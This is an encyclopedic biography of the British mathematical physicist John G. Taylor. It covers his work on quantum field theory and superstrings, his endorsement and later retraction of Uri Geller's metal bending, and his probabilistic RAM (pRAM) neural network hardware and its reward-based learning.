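# John G. Taylor: from mathematical physics to neural networks and consciousness

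## Training and career in theoretical physics

John Gerald Taylor (18 August 1931 – 10 March 2012) was a British mathematical physicist who held a chair at King's College London from 1971 to 1996. His early work was in quantum field theory, and in the 1980s he turned to supergravity and superstrings. Outside physics he was a broadcaster and bestselling author who for some years vouched for the metal bending of the performer Uri Geller. From 1990 he directed a centre for research on neural networks, systems of simple connected units in a brain or a machine that together process information. He later proposed a model of consciousness and thought that engineers could build it into machines.

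Taylor was born in Hayes, Kent, the son of an organic chemist, according to *The Extraordinary Mental Bending of Professor Taylor*, an otherwise hostile profile by the American mathematics writer Martin Gardner (1979). He entered Christ's College, Cambridge, in 1950 and took his doctorate in 1956. Most of the dates below come from the Encyclopedia.com entry *Taylor, John (Gerald)*. The year he retired from the chair comes from *In Memory of John G Taylor* (Cutsuridis and Hussain, 2013).

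| Years | Post |
|---|---|
| 1956–58 | Institute for Advanced Study, Princeton |
| 1958–60 | Fellow of Christ's College, Cambridge, and assistant lecturer in mathematics from 1959 |
| 1961–63 | Institute for Advanced Study again |
| 1963–64 | Senior research fellow, Churchill College, Cambridge |
| 1964–66 | Professor of physics, Rutgers University, New Jersey |
| 1966–67 | Fellow of Hertford College and lecturer at the Mathematical Institute, Oxford |
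| 1967–69 | Reader in particles and fields, Queen Mary College, London |
| 1969–71 | Professor of physics, University of Southampton |
| 1971–96 | Professor of mathematics, King's College London; emeritus from 1996 |

Sources disagree about who supervised Taylor's doctorate. *John Gerald Taylor, PhD*, on the genealogy site Academic Tree, lists the Cambridge physicist James Hamilton for 1953–54 and the mathematician Frank Smithies for 1956. Christopher Smith, who took his own doctorate under Taylor in 1986, commented on telescoper's obituary post, *R.I.P. Prof. John G. Taylor*, that Paul Dirac, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, had supervised Taylor's work on generalised functions, and that Robert Oppenheimer had supervised him afterwards at Princeton. Both accounts may be partly right, since Taylor could have learned from Dirac while someone else formally supervised him. But Smithies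 was a functional analyst and the thesis was on functional analysis, so the genealogy seems more reliable about the formal supervisor. Taylor already had his doctorate when he reached Princeton, so Oppenheimer can only have been a senior colleague.

### Fields, infinities and the thesis

Quantum field theory describes particles and forces as excitations of fields that obey quantum mechanics. A field is a quantity with a value at every point in space, such as air pressure, and an electron or a photon is the smallest ripple that its field can carry. To predict what happens when two particles collide, a physicist adds up contributions from everything that could happen in between, such as one particle emitting another and reabsorbing it. The short-lived particle in that loop can have any momentum, so the sum includes arbitrarily high momenta. These correspond to arbitrarily short distances, over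 which a field can still vary. In many loops, the contributions shrink too slowly at high momentum for the sum to be finite. A common case is the integral of dk/k over the momentum k, which grows without bound as the logarithm of the upper limit.

The usual cure is renormalisation. Physicists cut the sum off at some large momentum and rewrite the answer in terms of the masses and charges that experiments measure. In a successful theory the cutoff then drops out. (The Slavnov–Taylor identities, which control renormalisation in an important class of field theories, are the work of a different physicist, John Clayton Taylor, whose career the Royal Society summarises.)

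Renormalisation gave excellent numerical results, but in the 1950s it was still unclear what kind of mathematical object a quantum field is. A field has no well-defined value at an exact point, only averages over small regions. Mathematicians treat such objects as generalised functions. The best known is Dirac's delta function, which is zero everywhere except at a single point but has a total area of one. Delta functions can be added and differentiated, but the square of a delta function has no meaning. Calculations in field theory routinely multiply objects of this kind at the same point, and the infinities can be seen as a result of that undefined operation.

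Taylor's thesis was titled *Some applications of functional analysis in theoretical physics, and their developments*. Functional analysis is the study of spaces whose points may be functions, and of the operations that act on them. It suits field theory because a field has infinitely many degrees of freedom. The basic rules of quantum mechanics have essentially one mathematical realisation for a system with finitely many degrees of freedom, but infinitely many inequivalent ones for a field, and a physicist who picks the wrong one can get meaningless results even when the algebra is correct.

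### The 1958 proof of dispersion relations

One way to avoid the infinite sums is to leave the details of the forces unspecified, assume only a few general principles, and work out what follows from them. Taylor used this approach at Princeton in 1956–57, when he worked with the mathematician Hans Bremermann and the physicist Reinhard Oehme on proving dispersion relations for colliding particles. They published the result in *Physical Review* in 1958.

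The quantity at issue is the scattering amplitude F(ω), a complex number that fixes how likely two particles are to scatter at energy ω. Causality restricts it. No response can come before its cause, so the amplitude is built from signals that vanish at negative times, and a function built that way extends smoothly to complex values of ω with positive imaginary part. A smooth function of that type is determined by its values on the boundary. For a simple model in which neutral particles of mass μ scatter straight ahead, and leaving aside corrections for the behaviour at very high energy, the result is

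F(ω) = (2/π) ∫ ω′ Im F(ω′) / (ω′² − ω²) dω′,

with the integral running from μ to infinity. The imaginary part of the forward amplitude is proportional to the total rate of collisions, which experimenters can count. The formula then gives the whole amplitude from those counts. If measurements disagreed with it, the fault would lie in causality or some other basic assumption, since nothing else went in.

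The corresponding relation for light had been known since the 1920s. As Oehme explained more than thirty years later in *Dispersion Relations in Quantum Chromodynamics*, the relation is harder to establish for particles with mass. When they scatter at an angle, the integral includes energies at which the collision cannot physically happen, and one has to show that the amplitude can be sensibly continued to those energies. A fairly simple argument is enough for straight-ahead scattering of pions by pions or by nucleons (protons and neutrons), but scattering with a fixed sideways transfer of momentum requires the theory of functions of several complex variables.

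The main tool was the edge-of-the-wedge theorem. It applies, for example, to positive and negative pions colliding with nucleons. Each process has its own amplitude, which is smooth in its own region of complex energy and momentum. The two regions meet only along real values, as two wedges might touch at their edges. The amplitudes agree over a stretch of those real values where neither collision is physically possible. The theorem then guarantees a complex neighbourhood around that stretch in which both are smooth and equal, so they are pieces of a single function. Data on one process therefore constrain the other. Oehme recalled that the three of them called the result the *Keilkanten* theorem while they worked, and translated the German for publication.

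The region obtained this way is often still too small. To enlarge it, Taylor and his coauthors used a property of functions of two or more complex variables. For many domains, every function that is analytic there extends automatically to a larger domain. They chose a domain whose extension was already known. Finally, they treated the squared mass of the incoming particle as a variable. The dispersion relation is easy to establish for sufficiently negative values, and they analytically continued both sides of the equation from there to the true mass.

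That last step had a hole in it. Raymond Streater and Marcel Froissart raised the point privately, and Taylor (1961), in *A remark on the proof of dispersion relations in quantum field theory*, took it up. The 1958 paper had shown that the integrand is smooth in the mass variable within a strip, but the width of the strip might depend on the energy. Since the integral extends to infinite energy, a strip that kept narrowing could shrink to nothing, and the continuation would fail. The repair required a width that stays fixed above some energy, and Taylor treated the case of equal masses. (The note carries addresses at Orsay and at the Institut des Hautes Études Scientifiques, near Paris, which accounts for the empty year in the table.)

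Even with the repair, the proof covers pion–pion and pion–nucleon scattering only for momentum transfers up to a few pion masses. The method would work for two nucleons if the pion's mass were more than about 0.41 of the nucleon's, but the actual ratio is about 0.15. Oehme thought these limits had no physical meaning. They arise because the proof's general assumptions do not rule out certain particles that do not exist.

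Nikolai Bogoliubov and two Soviet colleagues, Medvedev and Polivanov, also proved the dispersion relations at about the same time, and Taylor credited them in a 1961 note with first identifying the crucial step in the mass variable. The edge-of-the-wedge theorem was the most lasting result. Others generalised it and used it well away from scattering. It is used, for example, in the proof that different local fields can describe exactly the same collisions. Oehme later defended his own theorem by arguing that the dispersion relations still hold in quantum chromodynamics, the modern theory in which pions and nucleons consist of quarks. His argument assumes that quarks never appear on their own, which physicists believe but which he did not prove.

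### Superstrings at King's

Renormalisation fails for gravity because each new order of the calculation brings new kinds of infinities, which no finite set of measured constants can absorb. By the early 1980s many theorists hoped that supersymmetry, a symmetry pairing the particles of matter with those of force, would make the infinities cancel. In 1982 and 1983 Taylor edited conference volumes on supergravity, which adds this symmetry to gravity. Superstring theory also replaces point particles with tiny vibrating strings, so that no interaction happens at a single point. Taylor and Alvaro Restuccia investigated whether the theory's predictions are finite at every order.

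Their 1987 paper, *Finiteness of Type II Superstring Amplitudes*, uses the "light-cone" form of the theory, which keeps only the physical vibrations of the string. In this form, the theory's agreement with relativity is no longer obvious, and an extra mathematical factor appears wherever strings split or join. They argued within this form that contributions from two or more loops vanish when fewer than four massless particles take part. Finiteness follows from that with some further assumptions.

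The weakness lay in the points where strings split and join. Later that year Jeff Greensite and Frans Klinkhamer showed in *Superstring Amplitudes and Contact Interactions* (1987) that light-cone amplitudes diverge even without loops, and that the theory needs extra "contact" terms to cancel the divergences. Restuccia and Taylor took such terms into account in a long 1989 article in *Physics Reports*. They claimed that fourth-order contact terms were enough for one version of the theory, the heterotic string. Taylor's book *Finite Superstrings* came out in 1992.

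Berkovits, a member of Taylor's own department, rebutted the claim in a footnote to *Finiteness and Unitarity of Lorentz-Covariant Green-Schwarz Superstring Amplitudes* (1993). He wrote that Restuccia and Taylor had used the wrong variable. They had followed the amplitude as a function of the distance ν between two nearby joining points. The variable that respects relativity is the position z of an external particle on the surface that the strings sweep out. Near the possible divergence, ν varies as the square root of z − y, where y is a fixed point. Substituting this into their expression ν⁻³ν̄ d²ν gives (z − y)⁻² d²z, which diverges. At the end of the paper, Berkovits thanked both men for useful discussions.

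Taylor's conclusion in the 1987 paper was right, but the argument for it missed the difficult part of the proof. In *Covariant Multiloop Superstring Amplitudes*, Berkovits (2004) listed the paper among arguments that had not ruled out divergences from colliding joining points. He credited Stanley Mandelstam with overcoming that obstacle and proving finiteness in 1992 by combining two formulations of the theory. Berkovits also offered a more direct proof, subject to two assumptions that he called mild.

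### *Black Holes* and fame

Most people who knew Taylor's name in the 1970s probably knew nothing of his research. He had trained as an actor, partly at a Manhattan studio, and frequently appeared on British radio and television. For a while he also answered readers' questions about sex for *Forum* magazine. His quantum mechanics textbook was published in 1969, the year he began modelling the brain, and several popular books followed. The most successful was *Black Holes: The End of the Universe?* (1973), an international bestseller about regions of space whose gravity is so strong that light cannot escape.

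Much of the book goes beyond physics. Taylor thought it quite possible that extraterrestrials had visited the Earth in ships powered by black holes, perhaps using Saturn as a staging post. He also suggested that Satan and his followers might have been disobedient aliens whose leader had thrown them into the power source. In the last chapter he considered whether souls might be structured forms of energy that could pass from one body to another. He reasoned that if the universe expands for ever, no worthwhile matter will remain for souls, and that if it collapses and rebounds, they might have to draw lots for bodies in the next cycle. He also speculated that someone who fell into a rotating black hole might come out in a parallel universe, and that two friends who entered different holes could be permanently separated.

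Critics disagreed about the book's science. Gardner, who had no wish to flatter Taylor, called it "not a bad introduction to black-hole theory" until the speculation starts. The British science fiction magazine Vector, reviewing a later American reprint, found the physics misleading. Its reviewer complained that Taylor described rockets scooping matter out of a collapsing star, although the collapse takes about half a second, and that he warned against making lethal miniature black holes in a laboratory, although this would need pressures far beyond any foreseeable equipment. The reviewer also objected that the book had gone through six printings without revision while the theory advanced, a complaint that applies equally to the publisher. Critics agreed about the speculation, which SF Encyclopedia's *Taylor, John* describes as fanciful, implausible and close to science fiction.

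None of this hurt Taylor's popularity with the public. In 1975, *New Scientist* readers voted him one of the world's top twenty scientists, and his picture appeared on the cover with those of Archimedes, Galileo, Newton, Darwin, Pasteur and Einstein. The poll measured fame, and it came two years after Taylor had appeared with Geller on BBC television, so some readers may have voted for him because he took spoon bending seriously.

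## The psychokinesis experiments and the retraction, 1973–1980

On 23 November 1973 Taylor appeared on BBC television's *The Dimbleby Talk-In* with Uri Geller, a young Israeli who claimed psychokinesis, the power to move or deform objects by thought alone. Geller reproduced a drawing that a production assistant had sealed in an envelope, bent and broke kitchen forks, and started dead watches by touching them. *Metal-Bending Research*, a sympathetic account in the Society for Psychical Research's Psi Encyclopedia, quotes Taylor as saying he had come as the "scientific hatchet man". Instead, Geller convinced him, and Taylor felt that he had lost "the whole framework with which I viewed the world", as Gardner quotes him. He needed many days to come to terms with it.

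The broadcast was poor evidence. *Uri Geller and science* (1973), a comment in *New Scientist* the following week, pointed out that many professional magicians perform similar feats, and proposed that Geller perform for a committee that included one. According to *Radical physics* (Bourke, 2019), a history of paranormal research at Birkbeck College in London, the journalist Joseph Hanlon added that Geller had had unguarded access to the forks beforehand. But viewers were already ringing the BBC to report that their own forks had bent, and children all over Britain claimed the same ability. Taylor began testing Geller and the children. He used the term "Geller effect" for the apparent bending of metal without enough physical force to explain it.

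In October 1974 Geller held a press conference at the Savoy Hotel to launch a record, but the journalists wanted to talk about spoon-bending. Taylor and John Hasted, professor of experimental physics at Birkbeck, stood up to vouch for him.

### Geller in the laboratory

Geller had visited King's on 20 June 1974. The fullest figures for Taylor's tests of him are in *Some Aspects of Performance at a Psychokinetic Task*, a doctoral thesis by Julian Isaacs, who believed in psychokinesis and tried to train people to use it. According to Isaacs (1984), in the main test Taylor put a brass strip on a letter balance and asked Geller to stroke the top of the strip gently with a finger. The strip was 220 mm long and 6 mm by 2 mm in cross-section. An electronic sensor tracked the movement of the pan, and a chart recorder, which Taylor had calibrated with weights, traced the pressure. Within 30 seconds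 the strip had bent upwards by 10 degrees, and the recorded pressure never rose above 20 grams. (Psi Encyclopedia gives half an ounce, or about 14 grams.) The pointer of the balance also bent, through 70 degrees, apparently without any contact. A second subject, "B", bent a copper strip upwards by 2 degrees, also without exceeding 20 grams of pressure.

The direction of the bend made the result striking, since a finger that presses down on a strip should not make it curve up. The 20-gram reading shows that Geller did not lean on the strip, but it does not exclude a quick squeeze between two fingers. To bend a strip by hand, a person pushes the middle one way and the ends the other. A balance responds only to the total force on its pan, and in this case the opposing pushes largely cancel, so the chart would show very little. Taylor's subjects were strong enough to bend his standard strips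 by hand, though not without visible effort, so he had to rely on watching closely to rule out a squeeze.

Taylor measured pressure more directly with an aluminium bar, 360 mm by 15 mm by 3 mm, which had a sensor in a hollow at its centre. Geller was to hold one end and stroke the middle. At first nothing happened. The bar then lay unattended for three minutes while Geller was with Taylor in another part of the laboratory, and when they looked again it had bent by 13 degrees. The sensor had recorded no more than 100 grams. Geller stroked the bar again and it bent by 43 degrees, but the sensor stopped working during this attempt. Taylor saw a small hole open in its silicon diaphragm, and a crack spread from it until the whole diaphragm fell apart. The bar was left on a desk and bent by another 29 degrees within three minutes.

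Taylor argued that 100 grams could not have bent the bar, and that nobody could have swapped it because his laboratory had the only one. The second argument is good, but the first is much weaker because the sensor could register only the pressure on the middle of the bar, and a person can bend a bar by its ends. The first bend also appeared when nobody was watching, and the largest came during the attempt in which the sensor failed.

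In some of the other tests, Geller was not allowed to touch the object. He held his hands over a plastic container holding a 6 mm crystal of lithium fluoride, and within ten seconds the crystal broke and part of it turned to powder. Taylor said that he could see the gap between hands and container the whole time. He etched the broken surface and found that the crack had started at one corner and spread rather slowly, but this did not establish what had caused it. On another occasion, a strip of softened aluminium bent by 30 degrees inside a closed tube of wire mesh. Two other witnesses were present, but the strip bent at some point during a fifteen-minute period in which Geller was bending other things nearby.

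That was typical of sessions with Geller. The physicist David Bohm, who tested him with Hasted at Birkbeck, said that Geller worked in a state of high excitement that spread to the experimenter, which "makes it hard to keep your mind on what is happening". Bohm was describing a difficulty for research, but conjurors distract audiences in much the same way.

### The children and *Superminds*

Taylor let children take their test pieces home. He put a metal strip in a clear plastic tube, closed both ends with rubber bungs, fixed the bungs in place with brass screws through the side of the tube, and covered the screw heads with marked wax. One teenage boy returned his tube within seven hours, apparently untouched, with the aluminium strip inside bent into an S. The strip was about 18 cm long and the tube about 2 cm wide, so he could hardly have bent it without taking it out. Gardner reports that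 another boy made a five-pound note appear in his tube.

Taylor published these results in *Superminds* (1975), where he wrote that "the strange metal bending phenomenon is genuine". To find a cause, he went through the known forces of nature and decided that only electromagnetism could carry energy from a person to a spoon. Eliot Slater (1977), in *Book Reviews*, complained that Taylor got no further than "some low-frequency electromagnetic effect" and offered no experimental evidence even for that. Taylor nevertheless applied the explanation to ghosts, poltergeists, mediums and psychic healing, and wondered whether the miracles of Jesus had the same explanation.

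Slater's main objection was that Taylor believed anything an eyewitness told him. In one of the book's stories, Geller's associate Andrija Puharich finds he has left a camera case in New York, and the next morning it turns up in Geller's room in Israel. Kirkus Reviews (1975) remarked that "a scientist looking is not the same thing as a scientific look".

The children's metal often bent when nobody was looking at it. A spoon would be straight one minute and twisted the next, or a child would put a paper clip in a pocket and take it out deformed. Taylor called this the "shyness effect". Isaacs points out that in 1975 and 1977 Taylor also reported bends and fractures that he had witnessed directly, apparently including the bending of the pointer on the letter balance. Gardner's statement that Taylor never saw anything bend is therefore too sweeping, at least as a summary of what Taylor claimed.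 But accepting shyness as a property of the effect was a serious mistake, because cheating also happens when nobody is looking, and Taylor could no longer count the most obvious sign of fraud against his subjects.

The American conjuror James Randi set out to show how easy fraud would be. Taylor refused to see him when he came to England in 1975, so Randi visited the laboratory disguised as a photographer and reporter. According to Gardner, who relied on Randi's own book, Randi pulled the bung from one of the sealed tubes and replaced it without Taylor noticing. He also bent an aluminium bar, scratched "Bent by Randi" on it and put it back among the exhibits.

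Taylor replied in 1977 that Randi had broken a tube while trying to pull out its bung during the filming of a television programme in London. Both stories could be true, since they seem to describe different occasions. If Taylor was right, the tubes were harder to open than Randi said. But the boy with the S-shaped strip had up to seven hours with his tube, while Randi had only a few moments. Even Isaacs advised caution about the tubes, because nobody had watched the children. King's had a better container, a sealed glass tube with a metal rod inside. Randi had designed these tubes, and the college's biophysics workshop made a set for testing Geller. Wellcome Collection's *Papers of M H F Wilkins* lists letters about them from 1974–75 between Taylor and Maurice Wilkins, the biophysicist who shared the Nobel Prize for DNA.

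### The Bath study

In 1975, the sociologist Harry Collins and the physicist Pamplin, both at the University of Bath, tested the shyness effect. They recruited six local children who said they could bend metal, and asked Randi for a protocol. Each child had to hold a spoon in a set way in front of a video camera. The shot included a clock, and later a candle flame, to prove that nobody had edited the tape. A second camera and some of the team were behind a one-way mirror.

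Collins and Pamplin discovered the cheating by accident, when one investigator left the room and a colleague behind the mirror saw a child bend the spoon by hand. They then tested for it deliberately by telling the observer in the room to relax after a while. Five of the six children cheated. One put a rod under her foot, three used both hands, and another tried to hide his hands under the table. The observer noticed none of this. In a later variation, the children were told about the hidden camera but still cheated when they were left alone.

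The study shows that children who claimed these powers would cheat if given the chance, and that an observer in the same room could miss it. It cannot show what Taylor's own subjects did at King's or at home. Isaacs objected that bright lights, isolation and unfamiliar experimenters had made real psychokinesis impossible. Those conditions might explain why the spoons stayed straight under observation, but not why the children then used their hands and feet.

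The sixth child, Julie Knowles, did not cheat. She was one of Hasted's favourite subjects, and in June 1977, aged 15, she returned to Bath to try for the $10,000 that Randi offered to anyone who could bend metal paranormally. She failed the test, which Hanlon helped to judge (Hanlon 1977, *Spoon-bending science*).

### The retraction

In July 1977 Taylor told Hanlon that he was "much less sure" there was any metal-bending effect at all. The children's powers had declined as he tightened the conditions, and none could perform under what he called "100 per cent" conditions. They could no longer repeat their old successes under loose conditions either. Yet a paper he published that year, perhaps written some time before, still concluded that the effect was genuine, and he defended the paper vigorously when the parapsychologist Charles Honorton criticised its controls.

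Meanwhile he was looking for the electromagnetic signals that his theory in *Superminds* required. He thought he had explained some of the minor effects. Subjects could repeatedly make a small object move by passing a hand near it, but weak electrical forces from static charge were enough to account for that. Objects never flew about the room under controlled conditions. Taylor had raised private money for this work and borrowed much of the equipment, but the money ran out that summer.

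Taylor and his colleague Eduardo Balanovski published the results in *Nature* in November 1978 as "Can Electromagnetism Account for Extra-Sensory Phenomena?". According to Science Frontiers' summary, *Stacked Deck In Esp Experiment*, they had surrounded people who claimed paranormal abilities with antennas, probes and magnetometers, and attached electrodes to their skin. Under strict controls, nothing paranormal happened. When they relaxed the controls, the phenomena returned, but the instruments still detected no unusual signal. They concluded that everything they had investigated, and metal bending in particular, had a normal explanation.

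Only the relaxed sessions tested the electromagnetic theory, because the strict ones produced no effect that a signal could accompany. Bending without a signal could mean that the subjects were cheating or that they were using some force other than electromagnetism.

In the second paper, *Is there any scientific explanation of the paranormal?*, Taylor and Balanovski (1979) tried to rule out other forces. They calculated that an electromagnetic field would have to be many orders of magnitude stronger than anything they had measured to produce the claimed effects. They also argued that neither any other known force nor quantum mechanics could account for the effects. Gardner quotes their claim that an undiscovered explanation would need energies beyond the human body "by a factor of billions". Taylor and Balanovski wrote that the two papers together made a strong argument against the paranormal.

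In *Science and the Supernatural* (1980), Taylor addressed the remaining possibility, a force that physicists had not discovered. Physics recognised four forces: gravity, electromagnetism and two that act inside the atomic nucleus. A fifth that could bend a spoon would have to overcome the electrical forces that hold the metal's atoms together. Taylor reasoned that such a force would be present all the time, not only when a psychic concentrated, and that physicists would have found it. They had seen no trace of one, even at strengths many orders of magnitude lower.

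Taylor made the requirement stricter than necessary. Metal bends when layers of atoms slip past each other, which takes far less force than tearing them apart, so a hand can bend a spoon. But a new force that pushed on a few grams of metal as hard as a hand does would still be easy to detect, so the conclusion still holds if the force acts all the time. A believer can reply that the force acts only when a mind switches it on. No known force behaves that way, and Taylor thought that anyone who wanted to keep a scientific outlook had to give up the idea. That is a reason to think such a force very unlikely, though not a measurement that rules it out.

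The book also reported that Taylor, on Randi's advice, had set up video cameras around the letter balance and repeated the tests. Geller tried for an hour without affecting the strip, and nobody else did better. When Geller ignored further invitations, Taylor concluded that he was a fraud. As Isaacs observed, that does not follow, because a performer could have many reasons for staying away from a laboratory. The failed repeats are much better evidence than the refusals, since they used the same apparatus that had produced one of Taylor's most impressive results. Taylor summed up the investigation by saying he had mostly found "poor experimentation, shoddy theory, and human gullibility".

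### Gardner's and Isaacs's objections

Gardner was pleased to have Taylor back among the sceptics but thought his reasons "as shaky as those that converted him". In his view, the lack of a theory is no argument against an observation. People knew that lodestones attract iron long before anyone could say why. Kepler correctly linked the tides to the moon, but Galileo refused to believe it because no theory explained it. Hasted, Bohm and two colleagues had used the example of magnetism in *Nature* in 1975 to defend their work with Geller.

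Gardner distinguished spoon bending from lodestones by the evidence. Conjurors knew how to fake metal bending, and the metal stayed straight whenever the controls were good enough. This is a better argument than Taylor's because it would still hold if someone discovered a fifth force. Gardner also used the findings that should have worried Taylor from the start: the shyness, the unwatched tubes and the powers that faded as conditions improved.

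Gardner goes a little too far, though, if he means that physics has no bearing on the question. He asked for controls in proportion to "the wildness of the claim", and metal bending is a wild claim largely because it conflicts with so much well-tested physics. Taylor's calculations are a good reason to demand very strict experiments, but they could not replace those experiments. In the *Nature* papers he came close to treating them as if they could. Collins thought Taylor had changed his mind this way, because once he could find no explanation in accepted physics, he had to give up the effect.

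Isaacs criticised the retraction because Taylor had reported specific results, with dimensions, angles and pressures, and then withdrew his support for all of them without saying which were wrong or how. *Science and the Supernatural* has only 14 pages on metal bending, and few of those concern Taylor's own work. Its foreword dismisses every paranormal claim, but the chapter on metal bending calls the evidence "suggestive but certainly not watertight". By Isaacs's account, Taylor now said that he had failed to record the force on his specimens in some tests. Isaacs thought this contradicted Taylor's use of the letter balance to record it, but Taylor could have recorded the force in some tests and not in others.

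The main complaint is fair, because a scientist who withdraws a published measurement should say what was wrong with it. Taylor's silence makes his early work hard to assess. He may have had a legal reason to say little. When Hanlon asked him in 1977 whether he had seen the French metal bender Jean-Pierre Girard use conjuring tricks, Taylor refused to answer but admitted that he had taken advice on libel law.

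Isaacs suspected that the experiments might have been sound and that Taylor had given them up because standing by them would have made his life too difficult. He called Taylor unique in the field for changing sides, but the physicist Jack Sarfatti, who had endorsed Geller after watching him at Birkbeck, publicly withdrew his endorsement in 1975 when Randi showed him how to produce the same effects. A vague retraction also does not make the original results any stronger. Isaacs admitted that Taylor's descriptions often lacked detail, and Taylor had given no exact conditions for the spoon that "subject D" supposedly bent by 90 degrees just by looking at it. The video tests gave readers a reason to distrust the letter-balance result, but Taylor never offered a specific explanation for the lithium fluoride crystal or the bar with the sensor, and Isaacs was still presenting both as evidence in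 1984.

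## Neural network research and leadership of the field

Taylor did most of his neural network research after the late 1980s, but he was returning to an old interest. *2nd CFP* (2012), a call for papers in his memory, dates his work in the field from 1969. His popular book *The Shape of Minds to Come* followed soon afterwards. In July 1972 he gave a talk, *Noisy Neural Networks*, at the two-day *Informal Meeting on Neural Networks* (1972) at the International Centre for Theoretical Physics in Trieste. That year the *Journal of Theoretical Biology* also published his paper *Spontaneous behaviour in neural networks* (1972).

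The noise in these models comes from synapses, the junctions through which one neuron affects another. A signal that reaches a synapse releases small packets of a chemical transmitter. The number varies from one signal to the next, and occasionally a packet escapes without a signal. The same input can therefore produce different outputs, and a network can be active without any input. This was familiar to a physicist, because statistical physics also calculates the probability of each state of a system instead of following one exact path. About thirty years later, Bugmann, Christodoulou and Clarkson still cited the 1972 paper when describing their own model of spiking neurons.

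Christopher Smith, a former student, recalled in a comment on telescoper's obituary post that Taylor "reverted to neural computing" after superstrings, having studied it as neurobiology in the 1970s. The two interests overlapped for several years. Paul Bressloff, whom Academic Tree lists as a neuroscientist, completed his doctorate under Taylor in 1988, a year before Taylor's long article on the finiteness of strings.

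### The pRAM

In papers published in 1988 and 1989, Taylor and Denise Gorse proposed an artificial neuron called the pRAM, or probabilistic random access memory. Engineers had long used ordinary computer memory as a simple neuron. Each of its N input lines carries a 1 if a pulse is present and a 0 if not, and together these digits form an address. The memory outputs the 0 or 1 stored at that address. A pRAM also has 2^N addresses, but each stores a probability of firing.

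Gorse and Taylor then worked with Trevor Clarkson, an electronic engineer at King's, on how to build a probabilistic RAM. The three applied for a US patent, *Digital artificial neuron based on a probabilistic ram*, in 1990. Their circuit stores each probability as an M-bit whole number. At every step it adds a random M-bit number to the stored one, and the unit fires if the sum is too large to fit in M bits. With 8 bits, a stored value of 154 overflows for 154 of the 256 possible random numbers, so the unit fires about 60% of the time. The largest 8-bit value is 255, so the unit is never certain to fire.

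The general formula is

P(fire) = Σ_u α_u Π_i [x_i u_i + (1 − x_i)(1 − u_i)].

Here x_i is the input on line i, for i from 1 to N. The address u is a string of N binary digits u_1 … u_N, and the sum covers all 2^N such strings. The number α_u is the firing probability stored at address u. The square bracket equals x_i if the address has a 1 in place i, and 1 − x_i if it has a 0. When all the inputs are 0 or 1, the product is 1 for the address that matches them and 0 for every other address, so the formula returns the number stored at the matching address.

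A companion patent, *Neural Processing Devices for Handling Real-Valued Inputs*, extended the pRAM to inputs between 0 and 1. A converter turns an input of 0.8 into a train of pulses in which each step has an 80% chance of carrying a pulse, so the address can change from step to step. If the pulses on separate lines are independent, the product in the formula is the share of steps on which each address comes up. A counter adds up the resulting spikes and uses their average to set the final output.

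Suppose that a unit with two inputs receives x_1 = 0.5 and x_2 = 0.8:

| Address u | Stored probability α_u | Share of steps | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0.1 | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 01 | 0.4 | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 | 0.06 |
| 11 | 0.9 | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 | 0.36 |

The contributions add up to a firing probability of 0.59.

Most artificial neurons multiply each input by a weight, add the results and fire more readily as the total rises. The unit in the table happens to do the same, since its formula simplifies to 0.1 + 0.5x_1 + 0.3x_2. But changing the last entry from 0.9 to 0.1 makes the unit fire readily when exactly one input is active and rarely when both are. No single weighted-sum unit can do this, because if each input raises the total on its own, both together must raise it further. A pRAM can represent any function of its binary inputs,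 since every address has its own entry.

Taylor and colleagues also argued that the pRAM was closer to biology than its rivals. Other random models usually added noise to the neuron's firing threshold, whereas the pRAM added it at the synapse, which Taylor's group described as the main source of randomness in real neurons. Their demonstration circuit has two pRAMs, each receiving its own last output and the other's. The pair has four possible states, and the current state determines only the probabilities of the next one. Such a circuit can stay active with no outside input, as in Taylor's 1972 work.

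### Learning from reward

A pRAM learns by trial and error. After each action the network receives a signal for success or failure, and each unit adjusts only the entry it has just used. If that entry is α_u, the change is

Δα_u = ρ[(a − α_u)r + λ(1 − a − α_u)p],

where a is 1 if the unit fired and 0 if it did not, r is 1 after a success and p is 1 after a failure. The constant ρ sets the speed of learning, and λ sets the weight of punishment relative to reward. Take an entry of 0.6, with ρ = 0.1 and λ = 0.5. If the unit fires and the network succeeds, the entry rises to 0.64. If it fires and the network fails, the entry falls to 0.57. Success therefore makes the unit more likely to repeat what it did, and failure makes it more likely to do the opposite.

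The inventors kept λ above zero to stop training from getting stuck on a poor solution. Without punishment, an action that worked only occasionally could reinforce itself until the unit did nothing else. A small ρ gives accurate results but slows training, so they suggested reducing ρ during training.

Every unit receives the same signal, which is cheap to build but crude, because a unit that did the wrong thing in a successful network is still rewarded, and only many trials can average out such errors. In *Learning probabilistic RAM nets using VLSI structures* (1992), Clarkson, Gorse and colleagues, including Taylor, therefore also allowed each unit its own rewards and penalties. They described this as a modified form of backpropagation, the standard method for working out how much each unit contributed to an error.

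Rewards may also arrive long after the action that earned them, as when a robot reaches its goal only after many turns. For this case, the first patent describes two records for each address, both of which fade with time. One tracks the address's recent use when the unit fired, and the other tracks its recent use when the unit stayed silent. When the reward comes, the unit adjusts each entry in proportion to these records, so the entries behind recent choices change most.

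Because an entry changes only when its address comes up, a pRAM learns nothing about patterns it was not trained on. An ordinary weighted-sum unit has less of this problem, since changing one weight affects its response to many patterns. In *The application of noisy reward/penalty learning to pyramidal pRAM structures*, Guan, Clarkson, Gorse and Taylor added noise during training and found that the networks could then recognise patterns in noisy images. This is to be expected, since random changes to a training pattern select neighbouring addresses, where the unit then learns similar responses.

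### Memory and hardware

The main drawback of the pRAM is that its memory doubles with every extra input. A unit with 4 inputs needs 16 entries, one with 20 needs more than a million, and one with 30 needs more than a billion. A neuron in the cerebral cortex has thousands of synapses, so a pRAM cannot copy one directly.

Designers avoided this by stacking small units in a pyramid. To handle 16 inputs, for example, four pRAMs with four inputs each can feed a fifth. The pyramid needs 80 entries instead of the 65,536 that a single unit would need, but it loses the pRAM's main advantage because it can no longer represent every function of the 16 inputs.

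According to *Neural network architecture with connection pointers* (Clarkson, 1996), a patent first filed in Britain in 1991, a chip could hold only a few pRAMs because the memory, random number generator and comparator took up so much space. Clarkson moved the stored probabilities to an ordinary memory chip next to the processor, so that one random number generator, one comparator and one learning circuit could serve 128 "virtual" pRAMs in turn. Each virtual pRAM had four inputs, and a table of pointers specified where each input came from, so a user could rewire the network by changing the table. A module could also exchange outputs with four neighbours.

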